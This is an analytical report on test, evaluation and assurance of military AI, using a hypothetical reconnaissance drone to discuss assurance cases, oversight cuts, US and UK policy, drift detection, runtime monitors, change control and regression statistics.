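In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University propose that Pentagon programmes use assurance cases for AI. The top-level claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Each programme has to fill in the details. For the drone, the scope might be flights below a certain height, and the intended outcome might be that the unit reports 85% of vehicles.

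Work on an assurance case has three phases. The team first writes the claims and agrees what evidence it needs and how reviewers will judge that evidence. Next, the team tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and retests until stakeholders accept the case. After fielding, the case remains valid only while the team keeps monitoring the system and reassesses it when something important changes.

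Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews miss faults that span specialisms. In their example, a robot passes both a penetration test and a safety review, although a crafted input could mislead its model and make it move dangerously. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and do not examine such inputs, while the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable without realising that an input could cause dangerous movement. Specialists also use different words for similar risks, and developers may have to rerun tests because each office wants its own report.

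This is a good argument for a shared case, but the framework is still an outline. It has no worked example or trial results, so the claim that it would speed up fielding is untested. It also leaves acceptance criteria and roles to each programme, so adopting it would not settle who accepts the risk of a poor model.

### Britain's directive

Britain has made part of this approach compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, requires projects to include AI-specific safety and security risks in the system's wider safety case. The security analysis must cover conventional weaknesses, poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Projects should also provide evidence that they have tested enough, for example by showing how much of the intended operating environment the tests covered.

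When AI replaces an existing method, a British project may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. Suppose analysts report 80% of vehicles in any weather without the detector. With it, they report 90% in clear weather but only 75% in snow, because they have come to rely on its flags. The argument would then hold in clear weather but not in snow.

The directive is also more specific than the American guide about who approves a system. Project teams rate the system's ethical risk, which includes unreliability and harm to people. Systems rated critical go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Those rated major go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee, and those rated moderate or minor stay with the service or command concerned.

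The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that would remain if all the planned controls worked as intended. If a project counts the analyst's review as a control but the analyst spots only half of the vehicles the model misses, the project may rate the risk too low and send the decision to people who are too junior. Testers should therefore measure how well the controls work before anyone settles the rating.

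The UK Ministry of Defence is still some way from applying all this. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Seventeen defence organisations had named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers set up governance and submit annual statements, but they do not test or certify systems. In their statements, they identified a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. The report is the ministry's own account and gives no test results for individual systems, so it is better evidence of the problems the organisations admit to than of how well they assure their AI.

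### A small case for the drone

Suppose the contractor has retrained the drone's model on winter footage. With version 2, the unit reported 70% of vehicles in snow. With version 3, it reports 180 of 200, or 90%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 85%. The cyber team tries to load 20 altered model files, and the drone's digital signature check rejects them all. If the two teams reported separately, both would probably record a pass.

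A small assurance case might support the top-level claim that a unit with the drone will report at least 85% of vehicles in snow.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Source | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 3 is good enough in snow** | The unit reported 180 of 200 vehicles | AI and operational testers | All the flights were in one region |
| **The contractor did not see the test footage** | Permissions and access log for the footage store | Cyber testers | A contractor account could read the store, and the log has a gap |
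| **Every drone runs version 3** | The signature check rejected 20 of 20 altered files | Cyber testers | The check still accepts version 2 |
| **Flags arrive in time under attack** | 97% arrived within 30 seconds | Cyber and operational testers | The attack lasted only an hour |

The contractor signed version 2 as well, so the drone's signature check accepts it as genuine. A technician could load it by mistake, or an intruder could load it from the maintenance laptop without forging anything. Neither team would have had much reason to report this, because version 2 has no known security flaw for the cyber team to object to and the AI team had moved on to version 3. But the winter result applies only to drones that run version 3. If a third of the drones ran version 2, the unit would report about 83% of vehicles in snow and miss its target.

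Making the drone refuse older versions would conflict with the operational test manual for AI, which calls for a way to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The programme could instead keep a signed list of approved versions and the conditions for each, with version 2 approved only for summer.

The contractor's access to the test footage could be serious for the AI result, because the 90% might be too high if the contractor's developers had studied the winter clips. A cyber tester might still call the finding minor, because nobody could change the footage. A reviewer who sees the access finding next to the test result can ask for new flights at a different site before accepting the claim.

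An assurance case does not make the evidence any stronger, so the 200 flights would still provide little evidence of how the drone performs in mountain snow. For a small model that sorts maintenance photographs, writing a case would probably take more effort than it was worth. A case is worth writing for the drone because a claim about the mission depends on results from several teams.

### The risk of confirmation bias

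Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

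Supporters of assurance cases reply that an ordinary test report can be just as biased, and its bias is harder to find because the report does not set out the argument. Some, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, recommend adding "defeaters", which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. The team must answer each one or leave it open for the decision-maker to see. The "remaining doubt" column in the drone's case is a simple version of this.

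The reply is convincing only if someone other than the claim's author looks for reasons to doubt the claim. The drone programme could have its AI and cyber testers each challenge the other team's claims.

Independent reviewers may still disagree about whether a case is strong enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people who would have to use such cases, identifies the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem. Reviewers also need to understand safety and data science. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI can create risks that are difficult to quantify in a safety case. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe a solution unless the design of the wider system limits the harm. For the drone, limiting the harm could mean having analysts watch all the video when it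 snows, whatever the model flags.

### Oversight after the staff cuts

Someone with no stake in the result should examine a programme's assurance case, however well written it is. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this for the largest American programmes.

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). He said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year.

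According to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which criticises the cuts, authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Programmes per civilian position therefore rose from about 2 to nearly 6, though this rough comparison leaves out military staff and contractors. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before about 90 programmes came off the list, but the fall from 265 to 173 in the letter suggests it is the number afterwards. Some programmes came off because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts do not account for every removal.

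Breaking Defense reported that DOT&E staff told GAO they had received more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise. The staff thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO (2026) also found that a halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. This is good evidence of a heavier workload, but it does not show how many faults the office has missed as a result.

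Some of the problems are older than the cuts. Four months before the order, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that DOT&E itself said testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. Restoring the old staff numbers would therefore not be enough for good AI oversight.

The Pentagon has publicly defended its workforce cuts in general terms. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had managed departures carefully and continued to fill critical roles. The comment came before GAO's report and was not specifically about DOT&E.

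DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) makes a better case for reorganising the work. In it, acting director Carroll Quade supports combining contractor, developmental and operational testing, and using data from a system's whole life, including its cyber authorisation. This would help the drone programme, but experts would have to join many programmes at the start. The report calls for a workforce with "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise", which is harder to maintain with 30 civilian positions than with 126.

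Smaller and faster programmes may be the most exposed to weak oversight. The "middle tier" of acquisition lets the services field equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff have since told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to require oversight of middle-tier programmes explicitly. A cheap drone with a new detector could easily take this route. If it were not on the Director's list, the most independent judgement of it would probably come from the service's own test agency.

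### The push for speed

The cuts came before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for fielding AI faster. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers the strategy removed were "long overdue for removal", but object that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not grown at the same pace. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

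They make a similar criticism of the national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June. Assurance is one of its four pillars, but the memorandum does not assign the work to an office or direct money to it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations and did not comment on the projects' status. As a result, there is little public evidence so far of the faster approach's benefits or drawbacks.

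Fielding a system quickly has military value that a test report can easily leave out. If the drone would find twice as many vehicles as the unit finds now, delaying it a year to perfect its winter performance could do more harm than good. Approving it only for summer at first is a much better compromise than skipping the winter test, because the unit would know when not to rely on the drone.

### What Congress has required

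The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on December 18, 2025, may eventually fill some of these gaps.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1512** | Cyber security policy for AI | Mid-June 2026 | No policy found |
| | Report to Congress on current AI security | August 31, 2026 | No report found |
| **1513** | Security framework for AI contractors | None; progress update due mid-June 2026 | No update found |
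| **1533** | Team to design AI model assessments | June 1, 2026 | No confirmation found |
| | Lead organisations for different uses of AI | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| | Standard assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| | Assessment of major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

The lack of public documents does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadlines, because the reports and updates go to congressional committees and may not be published.

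Section 1512 would be the most useful to cyber testers. According to ETO AGORA's copy of the text, the policy must address threats including model tampering, extraction and prompt injection, and must set standards for testing and monitoring. The list of threats does not name misleading sensor inputs, such as patterned covers, but it is not exhaustive.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) calls for a security framework for the companies that build and host AI for the Pentagon. The framework should extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' cyber security. It covers trained parameters, training data and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness. The drone's contractor would therefore have to protect its stored footage as well as the finished model. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against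 any resulting delay to AI development.

Section 1533 comes closest to addressing the authorising official's gap, because its framework must include performance standards and set the level of assessment according to the risk of the use. The team is led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. ETO AGORA's text does not name DOT&E among the members, although the Secretary can add other offices. Lawfare warns that the finished framework could emphasise safety less than the law's wording suggests, given the Pentagon's emphasis on acceleration. Adding DOT&E to the team would be a sensible safeguard.

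A fourth provision, section 1532, affects red teams. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it bans the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek or by companies in countries such as China and Russia, but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes including research and evaluation. A team that wanted to use a Chinese model to attack the drone would probably need a waiver, so it should apply early.

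For fiscal 2027, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models quickly. Incident reports would be especially useful to testers, who now have few public records of how military AI fails in use.

### How AI programmes have actually been tested

Public audits contain little about how testers examined particular AI components. GAO's review of DOT&E covers staffing and oversight. In a separate audit of Pentagon test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and doing more repeated testing during development. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit covers weapons in general, so it supports the case for planning tests early but does not show whether anyone checked a model's training data.

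DOT&E's annual report organises its assessments by service and programme and has no chapter on AI. In the introduction, Quade calls for sustained investment in test facilities for AI and other emerging technologies, which suggests that the shortage reported a year earlier persists.

No public audit appears to follow an AI component from its training data to the decision to field it. An auditor could learn a great deal from even one such case by checking whether testers received the data they asked for, whether the fielded version was the one they tested, and who accepted the remaining risks.

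## Detecting model drift in service

Even if every fielded drone runs the model version that testers approved, that version can become less accurate as the seasons change or the enemy starts using different vehicles. Such changes are called drift. The Department of Defense manual on operational test of AI requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift" but leaves the method to them. Drift is hard to detect because nobody in the field has marked where the vehicles are, so the unit cannot count the model's misses.

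### Three kinds of drift

| What changes | Example for the drone | Visible without the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| **The inputs** (covariate shift) | Snow covers the ground | Yes, in the images |
| **The mix of classes** (label shift) | The enemy replaces half its tanks with trucks | Partly: the mix of flags changes, but it would also change if the model began to mistake tanks for trucks |
| **The link between input and right answer** (concept drift) | The enemy starts moving troops in ordinary civilian pickups | No |

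In the pickup example, the video looks the same as before, and the model still classifies every pickup as civilian with high confidence. The unit would probably learn of the problem from a patrol or an intelligence report. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of cyberattack detection, describes concept drift as harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the data alone.

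### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people in the data behind a credit model. The analyst sorts old and new data into bins and adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the drone's training footage was 50% grass, 30% sand and 20% mud, and recent footage is 30% grass, 30% sand and 40% mud:

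(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) + 0 + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24

No term in the population stability index can be negative, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another. By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher calls for action. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use these thresholds without considering how often they give a false alarm or miss a real change.

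The error rates depend heavily on sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the index averages about (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of new observations) when the old dataset is large. With ten bins and 50 images, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift, using ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200. For the drone, an index of 0.24 from 20 independent clips would have roughly a 9% chance of arising without any change, while the same index from 200 clips would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

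A real change in the footage can raise the index without making the model less reliable. If the model finds vehicles on mud as easily as on grass, for example, extra mud doesn't matter. The index can also stay low during a serious failure. If snow rises from 1% to 5% of the footage, the index is only 0.07, but if an opponent moves only in snow, all its vehicles will pass when the model performs worst. The pickups would not change the index. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where criminals imitate normal transactions and the input statistics stay normal while the model's reliability falls.

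The formula also fails if the training footage contained no snow, because it then divides by zero. Software usually replaces the zero with a small share, and the size of that share affects the index. If 5% of the new footage has snow, the index is 0.19 with a substitute of 0.1% and 0.43 with a substitute of 0.001%.

The programme should also monitor how many flags the model raises per flight hour, because an overall accuracy score can hide changes at the detection threshold. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a malware detector's performance over 14 months. Its score for ranking malicious files above harmless ones never fell below 0.9986 out of 1, but in one month the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% of them.

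### Comparing several variables at once

The index measures change in one variable at a time. Suppose 20% of the footage has snow and 20% was filmed at dusk, both before and after a change, but all the snow footage is now from dusk. The index for each variable is zero, although the model's input contains a new combination of conditions.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares whole images, using the numbers the model computes to describe each one. Its squared value is:

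average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same conditions, images are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but 0.6 between them, the result is 0.4. To check whether chance could explain a result, software repeatedly shuffles images between the two sets and recalculates it.

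Simpler methods can detect drift that MMD misses. In Singh's simulation, MMD rarely gave a false alarm, but at its default settings it missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced by changing people's ages. A standard test of each variable separately detected up to 90% of that drift. A programme should therefore try several methods on the changes it expects before choosing one.

### Evidence from aerial images and radar

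In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three classifiers on one public collection of aerial images and tested them on two others. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. With the same change of dataset, the most robust classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

The study then tested drift detectors. Methods that compared a batch of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data generally worked better with larger batches. Methods that judged each image separately gave an immediate answer but were weaker. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they would pick out the unfamiliar one only 71% to 77% of the time. The study is good evidence that drift can matter for aerial images, but it cannot show how much snow would harm the drone, because the image collections differed in several ways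 at once and the models classified scenes rather than finding vehicles.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used measured radar data from changing sea conditions to test ways of estimating a detector's error rate without knowing the right answers. A common method infers the error rate from the model's own confidence, so an average confidence of 90% implies a 10% error rate. This method's estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points because the detector often remained confident when it was wrong. Two new methods, which compare the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in the training labels, were off by about 4 and 2 points.

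The new methods could still give a drone unit a misleading error estimate. If half the training examples contained a vehicle but only 10% of the images in service did, a perfect detector would appear to have a 40% error rate. The methods can also miss errors that cancel out, such as ten tanks labelled as trucks and ten trucks labelled as tanks. They are more useful for deciding when to investigate than as a substitute for counting actual errors.

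### Checking a labelled sample

The direct method is to have someone watch a sample of recorded video, mark every vehicle and compare the marks with the model's flags. This can reveal all three kinds of drift if the person knows the right answers. An analyst who had not heard about the pickups would mark them as civilian too.

Labels allow very fast detection of drift once they are available. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, a project with Pentagon funding, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) developed a chart that accumulates evidence of a mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and the right answers. They trained a classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals but left aeroplanes and birds out of the training images. Aeroplanes and birds then made up half the monitored images from number 3,501 onwards, and the chart signalled a mismatch at number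 3,533.

The experiment supplied the correct label for every image at once. At ten labelled images a day, labelling the same 33 images would take more than three days. Labels also arrive late because, as Zang and colleagues explain, uncooperative targets are hard to verify and may require other sources or later analysis.

The work can take many hours when vehicles are rare. Suppose the unit wants a sample with 100 vehicles, about enough to notice that the miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. If one clip in 50 contains a vehicle, someone has to watch 5,000 clips, which takes about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Checking only the flagged clips would be much faster, but it would reveal false flags and almost none of the misses. That makes it a poor choice for winter, because simulated bad weather in *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) appeared to make detectors miss objects rather than raise false alarms.

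MMD can give a result without labels as soon as there is enough footage, but it cannot measure the miss rate. A sensible compromise is to label a small random sample regularly and a larger one when MMD or the flag rate changes. Analysts can also look first at clips from places where a patrol or another sensor reported vehicles, but they should report those results separately because the clips are not a random sample.

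### Telling drift from a fault or an attack

Suppose the drone's flags per flight hour fall by a third over two weeks. Snow may be making vehicles harder to detect, the camera may be losing focus, an intruder may be raising the detection threshold a little each day, or there may simply be fewer vehicles.

One stream of data may not be enough to tell whether a sensor has drifted or the quantity it measures has changed. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves this for a simple sensor whose reading is the true value plus an error and random noise. A slow rise in the true value and an equal rise in the error produce identical data. In simulations with one stream, Klymenko's method correctly attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor. With a second stream that measured the rate of change independently,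 it did so for 198 of 213. For the drone, the second stream could come from another drone's camera filming the same scene.

Attacks make the problem harder. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated all three causes at oil wells. At the main site, the software detected every ordinary attack but identified only 42% as attacks when the alarm went off, and 73% six hours later. Slow sensor drift and gradual attacks were among the hardest to identify. When the attacker knew how the monitoring worked, the software detected the attack in 45% of trials and almost never identified it as one.

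Sending unclear cases to an analyst reduced the expected loss, and waiting six hours reduced it further. However, the calculation assigned no loss to waiting. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that deciding immediately is better if each extra hour of an attack adds more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of the loss from missing the attack altogether. A drone unit should therefore disconnect the maintenance laptop while it investigates, since this does little harm.

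Before restarting anything, the unit should save the logs, the model file and recent video. The following checks can then narrow down the cause.

| Check | Weather or terrain | Camera fault | Altered model or settings | Disguised vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run fixed test clips on the drone** | Same result as before | Same result | Usually a different result | Same result |
| **Compare drones in the same area** | All decline | One declines | Only altered drones decline | All decline near those vehicles |
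| **Check file fingerprints, settings and access logs** | Normal | Normal | Mismatch or unexplained access | Normal |
| **Compare image statistics** | Whole scene changes | Blur, noise or marks on every flight | Little change | Little change |

The fixed clips are a good place to start because they bypass the camera. If their results change, the problem is in the model, its settings or the onboard computer. The maintenance records may then show an innocent cause, such as a change to data processing, which *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) lists among the causes of concept drift. A changed threshold with no matching maintenance record should count as a security incident until someone explains it.

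Clean logs do not rule out disguised vehicles, so someone still has to look at the video. A drift alarm is also weak evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports that few drift alarms coincided with poisoned data in tests on networks of connected devices.

If the checks disagree, the unit should record the cause as undetermined and send the case to both the AI and cyber teams. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners (NSA, 2025) supports this shared responsibility by listing drift as a data security risk, alongside poisoning and the data supply chain.

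### Runtime assurance

Drift statistics may take several flights to show a problem. In runtime assurance, a monitor can respond during the flight by switching from the model to a simpler fallback. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental test of AI describes a monitor that may check whether the current input or the system's state was rare in training, whether the model's output is outside its usual range, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. The drone's fallback could be an analyst who watches all the video.

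| Part | What testers must establish | Possible test for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | It recognises when the model is and is not dependable | Fly in snow and clear weather, and count missed and needless switches |
| **Switch** | It changes to the fallback and back reliably and in time | Fly over patchy snow and see whether it keeps switching |
| **Fallback** | It performs the mission well enough when used | Measure analysts' reports after several hours of watching all the video |
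| **Whole system** | The parts cause no new problems together, and power and cooling are sufficient | Run everything on a hot day while cyber testers try to disable the monitor or force the fallback |

A monitor can do more harm than good. Suppose the unit reports 90% of vehicles in clear weather and 70% in snow when it uses the model, and 80% in any weather when it uses the fallback. If it snows on 10% of flights and every flight passes the same number of vehicles, the average without a monitor is 88%. A monitor that recognises 90% of the snowy flights and switches to the fallback raises the figure for snow to 79%, which adds 0.9 points to the average. If it also switches needlessly on 10% of clear flights, the average falls by the same 0.9 points. The programme might still want the monitor if opponents prefer to move in snow.

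### Monitoring disconnected platforms

Small drones have little computing power to spare for monitoring. Almansour and Tonguz timed their detectors on a separate graphics processor with 14 GB of memory, so detection might be much slower on a drone's onboard computer. Their timings also leave out the time needed to collect a batch of images. If the drone recorded one sufficiently different scene per minute, a batch of 64 would take over an hour, which may be longer than a flight.

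A drone with a weak radio link can send a short summary, such as the number of images in each bin and the flag rate, and store random clips for analysts to collect after landing. If the link fails for a week, the model statistics and security logs will both arrive late. Until they arrive, the monitoring display should show the drone's condition as unknown, because a lack of alarms would not mean that the drone is working properly. Lost drones can also skew the recovered recordings. If more drones crash in snow, the recordings will contain too little snow, even though it causes the most trouble.

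Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If software tests ten independent statistics after each flight, each with a 5% false alarm rate, each flight has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Stricter thresholds reduce that chance, but Singh warns that they also make real drift harder to detect. Before fielding, testers should play recorded footage with a known change through the whole monitoring system, with the radio link working and then cut, and measure how many flights pass before the unit receives an alarm.

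## Controlling changes to the model and deciding when to retest

A drift alarm can mean that conditions have changed while the model has stayed the same. But often someone changes the system on purpose, such as when the contractor delivers a retrained model, a technician fits a new camera, or a cyber team installs a security patch. The old test results may then no longer apply. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental test lists the rapid pace of such changes as one reason results from particular AI tests are hard to generalise.

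Defence programmes already have change control, in which someone records, reviews and approves each change to a system's hardware, software and settings. Cyber teams use it to keep out unauthorised changes. AI testers can use the same records to decide when to retest, provided the change was recorded.

### Six changes that can alter behaviour

Several of these changes call for a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that nothing that used to work has stopped working.

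| Change | Would cyber change control notice it? | AI testing that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | Yes, because the model file is new | Regression test, then flights in the conditions that the retraining should improve |
| **New data feed** | Usually, if it needs a new connection; perhaps not if only the content of an existing feed changes | Data checks first, then a regression test |
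| **New sensor** | Yes for a new camera; perhaps not for a new lens or exposure setting | Flights with the new camera, because old footage cannot show its effect |
| **Compression for smaller hardware** | Yes, but it may look like a repackaged copy of an approved model | Regression test on the smaller computer, including its speed |
| **Security patch beneath the model** | Yes, because the cyber team installs it | The same fixed clips before and after the patch |
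| **New mission** | No, because no file or part changes | Comparison of the new conditions with past tests, then tests of any gaps |

Compression can change a model's answers because it often stores each parameter less precisely. An 8-bit number, for example, has only 256 possible values. If the drone shows a flag when the model's score reaches 0.50, a vehicle that scored 0.52 before compression might score 0.49 afterwards, and the analyst would no longer see a flag for it. Vehicles in snow would probably be among the first to lose their flags, since the model already gives them lower scores.

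A security patch can have a similar but usually much smaller effect. If it replaces a mathematics library, the computer may round numbers differently, which matters only for scores very close to the threshold.

The new mission is the hardest case for change control. If the unit moved its drones from farmland to a city, every file fingerprint would still match and every security check would pass, even though the model might never have been trained or tested on vehicles between tall buildings. These checks can't detect the move, so someone who knows where the unit is going has to tell the testers.

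### Authorisation after a change

Under the Department of Defense tailoring guide, adding a model to an authorised system typically requires no new authorisation unless the system's risk posture changes. The authorising official makes the final decision. The cyber team must still scan each new model.

The guide does not define a change in risk posture. For the drone, retraining the detector would probably not count if the contractor and computer stayed the same, but switching to a detector that sent video to the contractor's cloud service probably would, because it would give an attacker a new way in.

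This rule is sensible for cyber risk, but it makes reauthorisation a poor trigger for AI testing. A new detector could miss twice as many vehicles in snow as the old one without giving attackers a new way in, and the existing authorisation would remain valid.

The guide's requirement to retest the model after serious security fixes is more useful to AI testers, but it appears in the section on model development. The guide's advice on monitoring fielded systems is to apply patches, and it does not repeat the requirement to retest. The drone's test plan should therefore state that the requirement also applies in service.

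### Triggers, versions and the way back

The tailoring guide describes it as "key" to define the conditions for retraining before operations begin. The Department of Defense manual on operational test of AI goes further and requires the programme manager's maintenance plan to include criteria that will trigger operational and live fire tests after fielding. Neither official document gives example thresholds.

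The manual also requires event plans to identify how a model's inputs and outputs have changed over time, using data and model versioning. For the drone, the record should identify the training footage, detection threshold, compression method, onboard software and camera as well as the model version, because two drones that both run version 3 could give different results if any of these differ.

The programme also has to keep the model file itself, because training is partly random and the contractor might be unable to recreate version 2 from its training recipe.

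An old file is useful only if the unit can go back to it. The manual calls for the ability to roll back, and DoD's (2024) manual on operational test of software requires testers to confirm that rollback works. They should try it on a current drone, because version 2 may not run properly with a newer camera or operating system. They should also time it, since a unit with 40 drones and one maintenance laptop would need over 13 hours if each drone took 20 minutes.

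These triggers for the drone use invented thresholds:

| Trigger | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New model file** | Any, including a compressed copy | Lead AI tester | Regression test on the drone's computer, then 60 passes before general use |
| **New source of training footage** | Any footage from a new supplier | Data manager | Check labels and look for planted images before training |
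| **Camera change** | Any new part, lens or camera software | Maintenance officer | Film the same scenes with both cameras; refuse the change if the model finds 3 points fewer vehicles |
| **Security patch** | Any patch to the onboard computer | Cyber lead | Rerun fixed clips; call in the AI team if over 0.5% of flags change or processing slows by 10% |
| **New mission** | A region, season, height or vehicle type outside the approved list | Unit's operations officer | Analysts watch all the video until testers have checked the gap |
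| **Poor results in service** | Unit reports fewer than 80 of 100 vehicles in a labelled sample | Programme manager | Investigate; revert if an older version does better in the same conditions |
| **Accumulated small changes** | Five since the last flight test, or 12 months | Lead operational tester | 60 passes in current conditions |

The threshold for new footage is "any" rather than a percentage because poisoning experiments on language models suggest that a small, fairly fixed number of examples can be enough to poison a model. A 2% limit would let 1,000 unchecked images into a dataset of 50,000.

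If the model fails a check after a security patch, removing the patch would restore its performance but reopen the weakness. The plan should name one person to decide whether to remove it, on advice from both teams. In the meantime, the drone could fly with the patch while analysts watch all the video.

### A regression test on 1,000 images

Suppose the contractor delivers an update and testers run the old and new models on the same 1,000 images, each showing one vehicle. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920.

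| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The 880 images on which both models are right or both are wrong do not help to show which is better. The standard method, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the other 120. If the models were equally accurate, each of these images would be as likely to favour one as the other, and testers would expect a split of about 60 to 60. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

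(70 − 50)² ÷ (70 + 50) = 400 ÷ 120 = 3.3

This result is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points. The test therefore does not establish an improvement, but this is no reason to reject the update, because a substantial fall in overall accuracy is unlikely. If the programme only needs evidence that the new model is no more than one point worse, the test provides it.

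But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure. Suppose 200 of the images show mobile missile launchers, the vehicles that matter most to the mission, and 40 of the 50 new errors are on those images.

| Vehicles | Images | Old model right | New model right | Newly right | Newly wrong | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile launchers** | 200 | 180 (90%) | 145 (73%) | 5 | 40 | 27.2 |
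| **All others** | 800 | 720 (90%) | 775 (97%) | 65 | 10 | 40.3 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) | 70 | 50 | 3.3 |

The overall change is small because two large changes partly cancel out. The new model misses 35 more launchers and 55 fewer other vehicles. If missing a launcher does more than about 1.6 times (55 ÷ 35) as much harm as missing another vehicle, the update makes the drone worse for its mission.

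The programme should name its critical vehicle types before the test. If testers check six types separately at the 5% level, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. The images also need to be independent. If the 1,000 images were really 100 groups of ten near-identical frames, the split of 70 to 50 would be more like 7 to 5, which is very weak evidence of a change.

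Testers can also look for new faults in unlabelled footage. The Department of Defense manual lists differential testing, which means running similar programs on the same input and treating any disagreement as a possible fault. If two models disagreed on 2% of 50,000 unlabelled images, an analyst would have 1,000 to check. The comparison would not reveal any vehicle that both models missed.

### Using the same test set again

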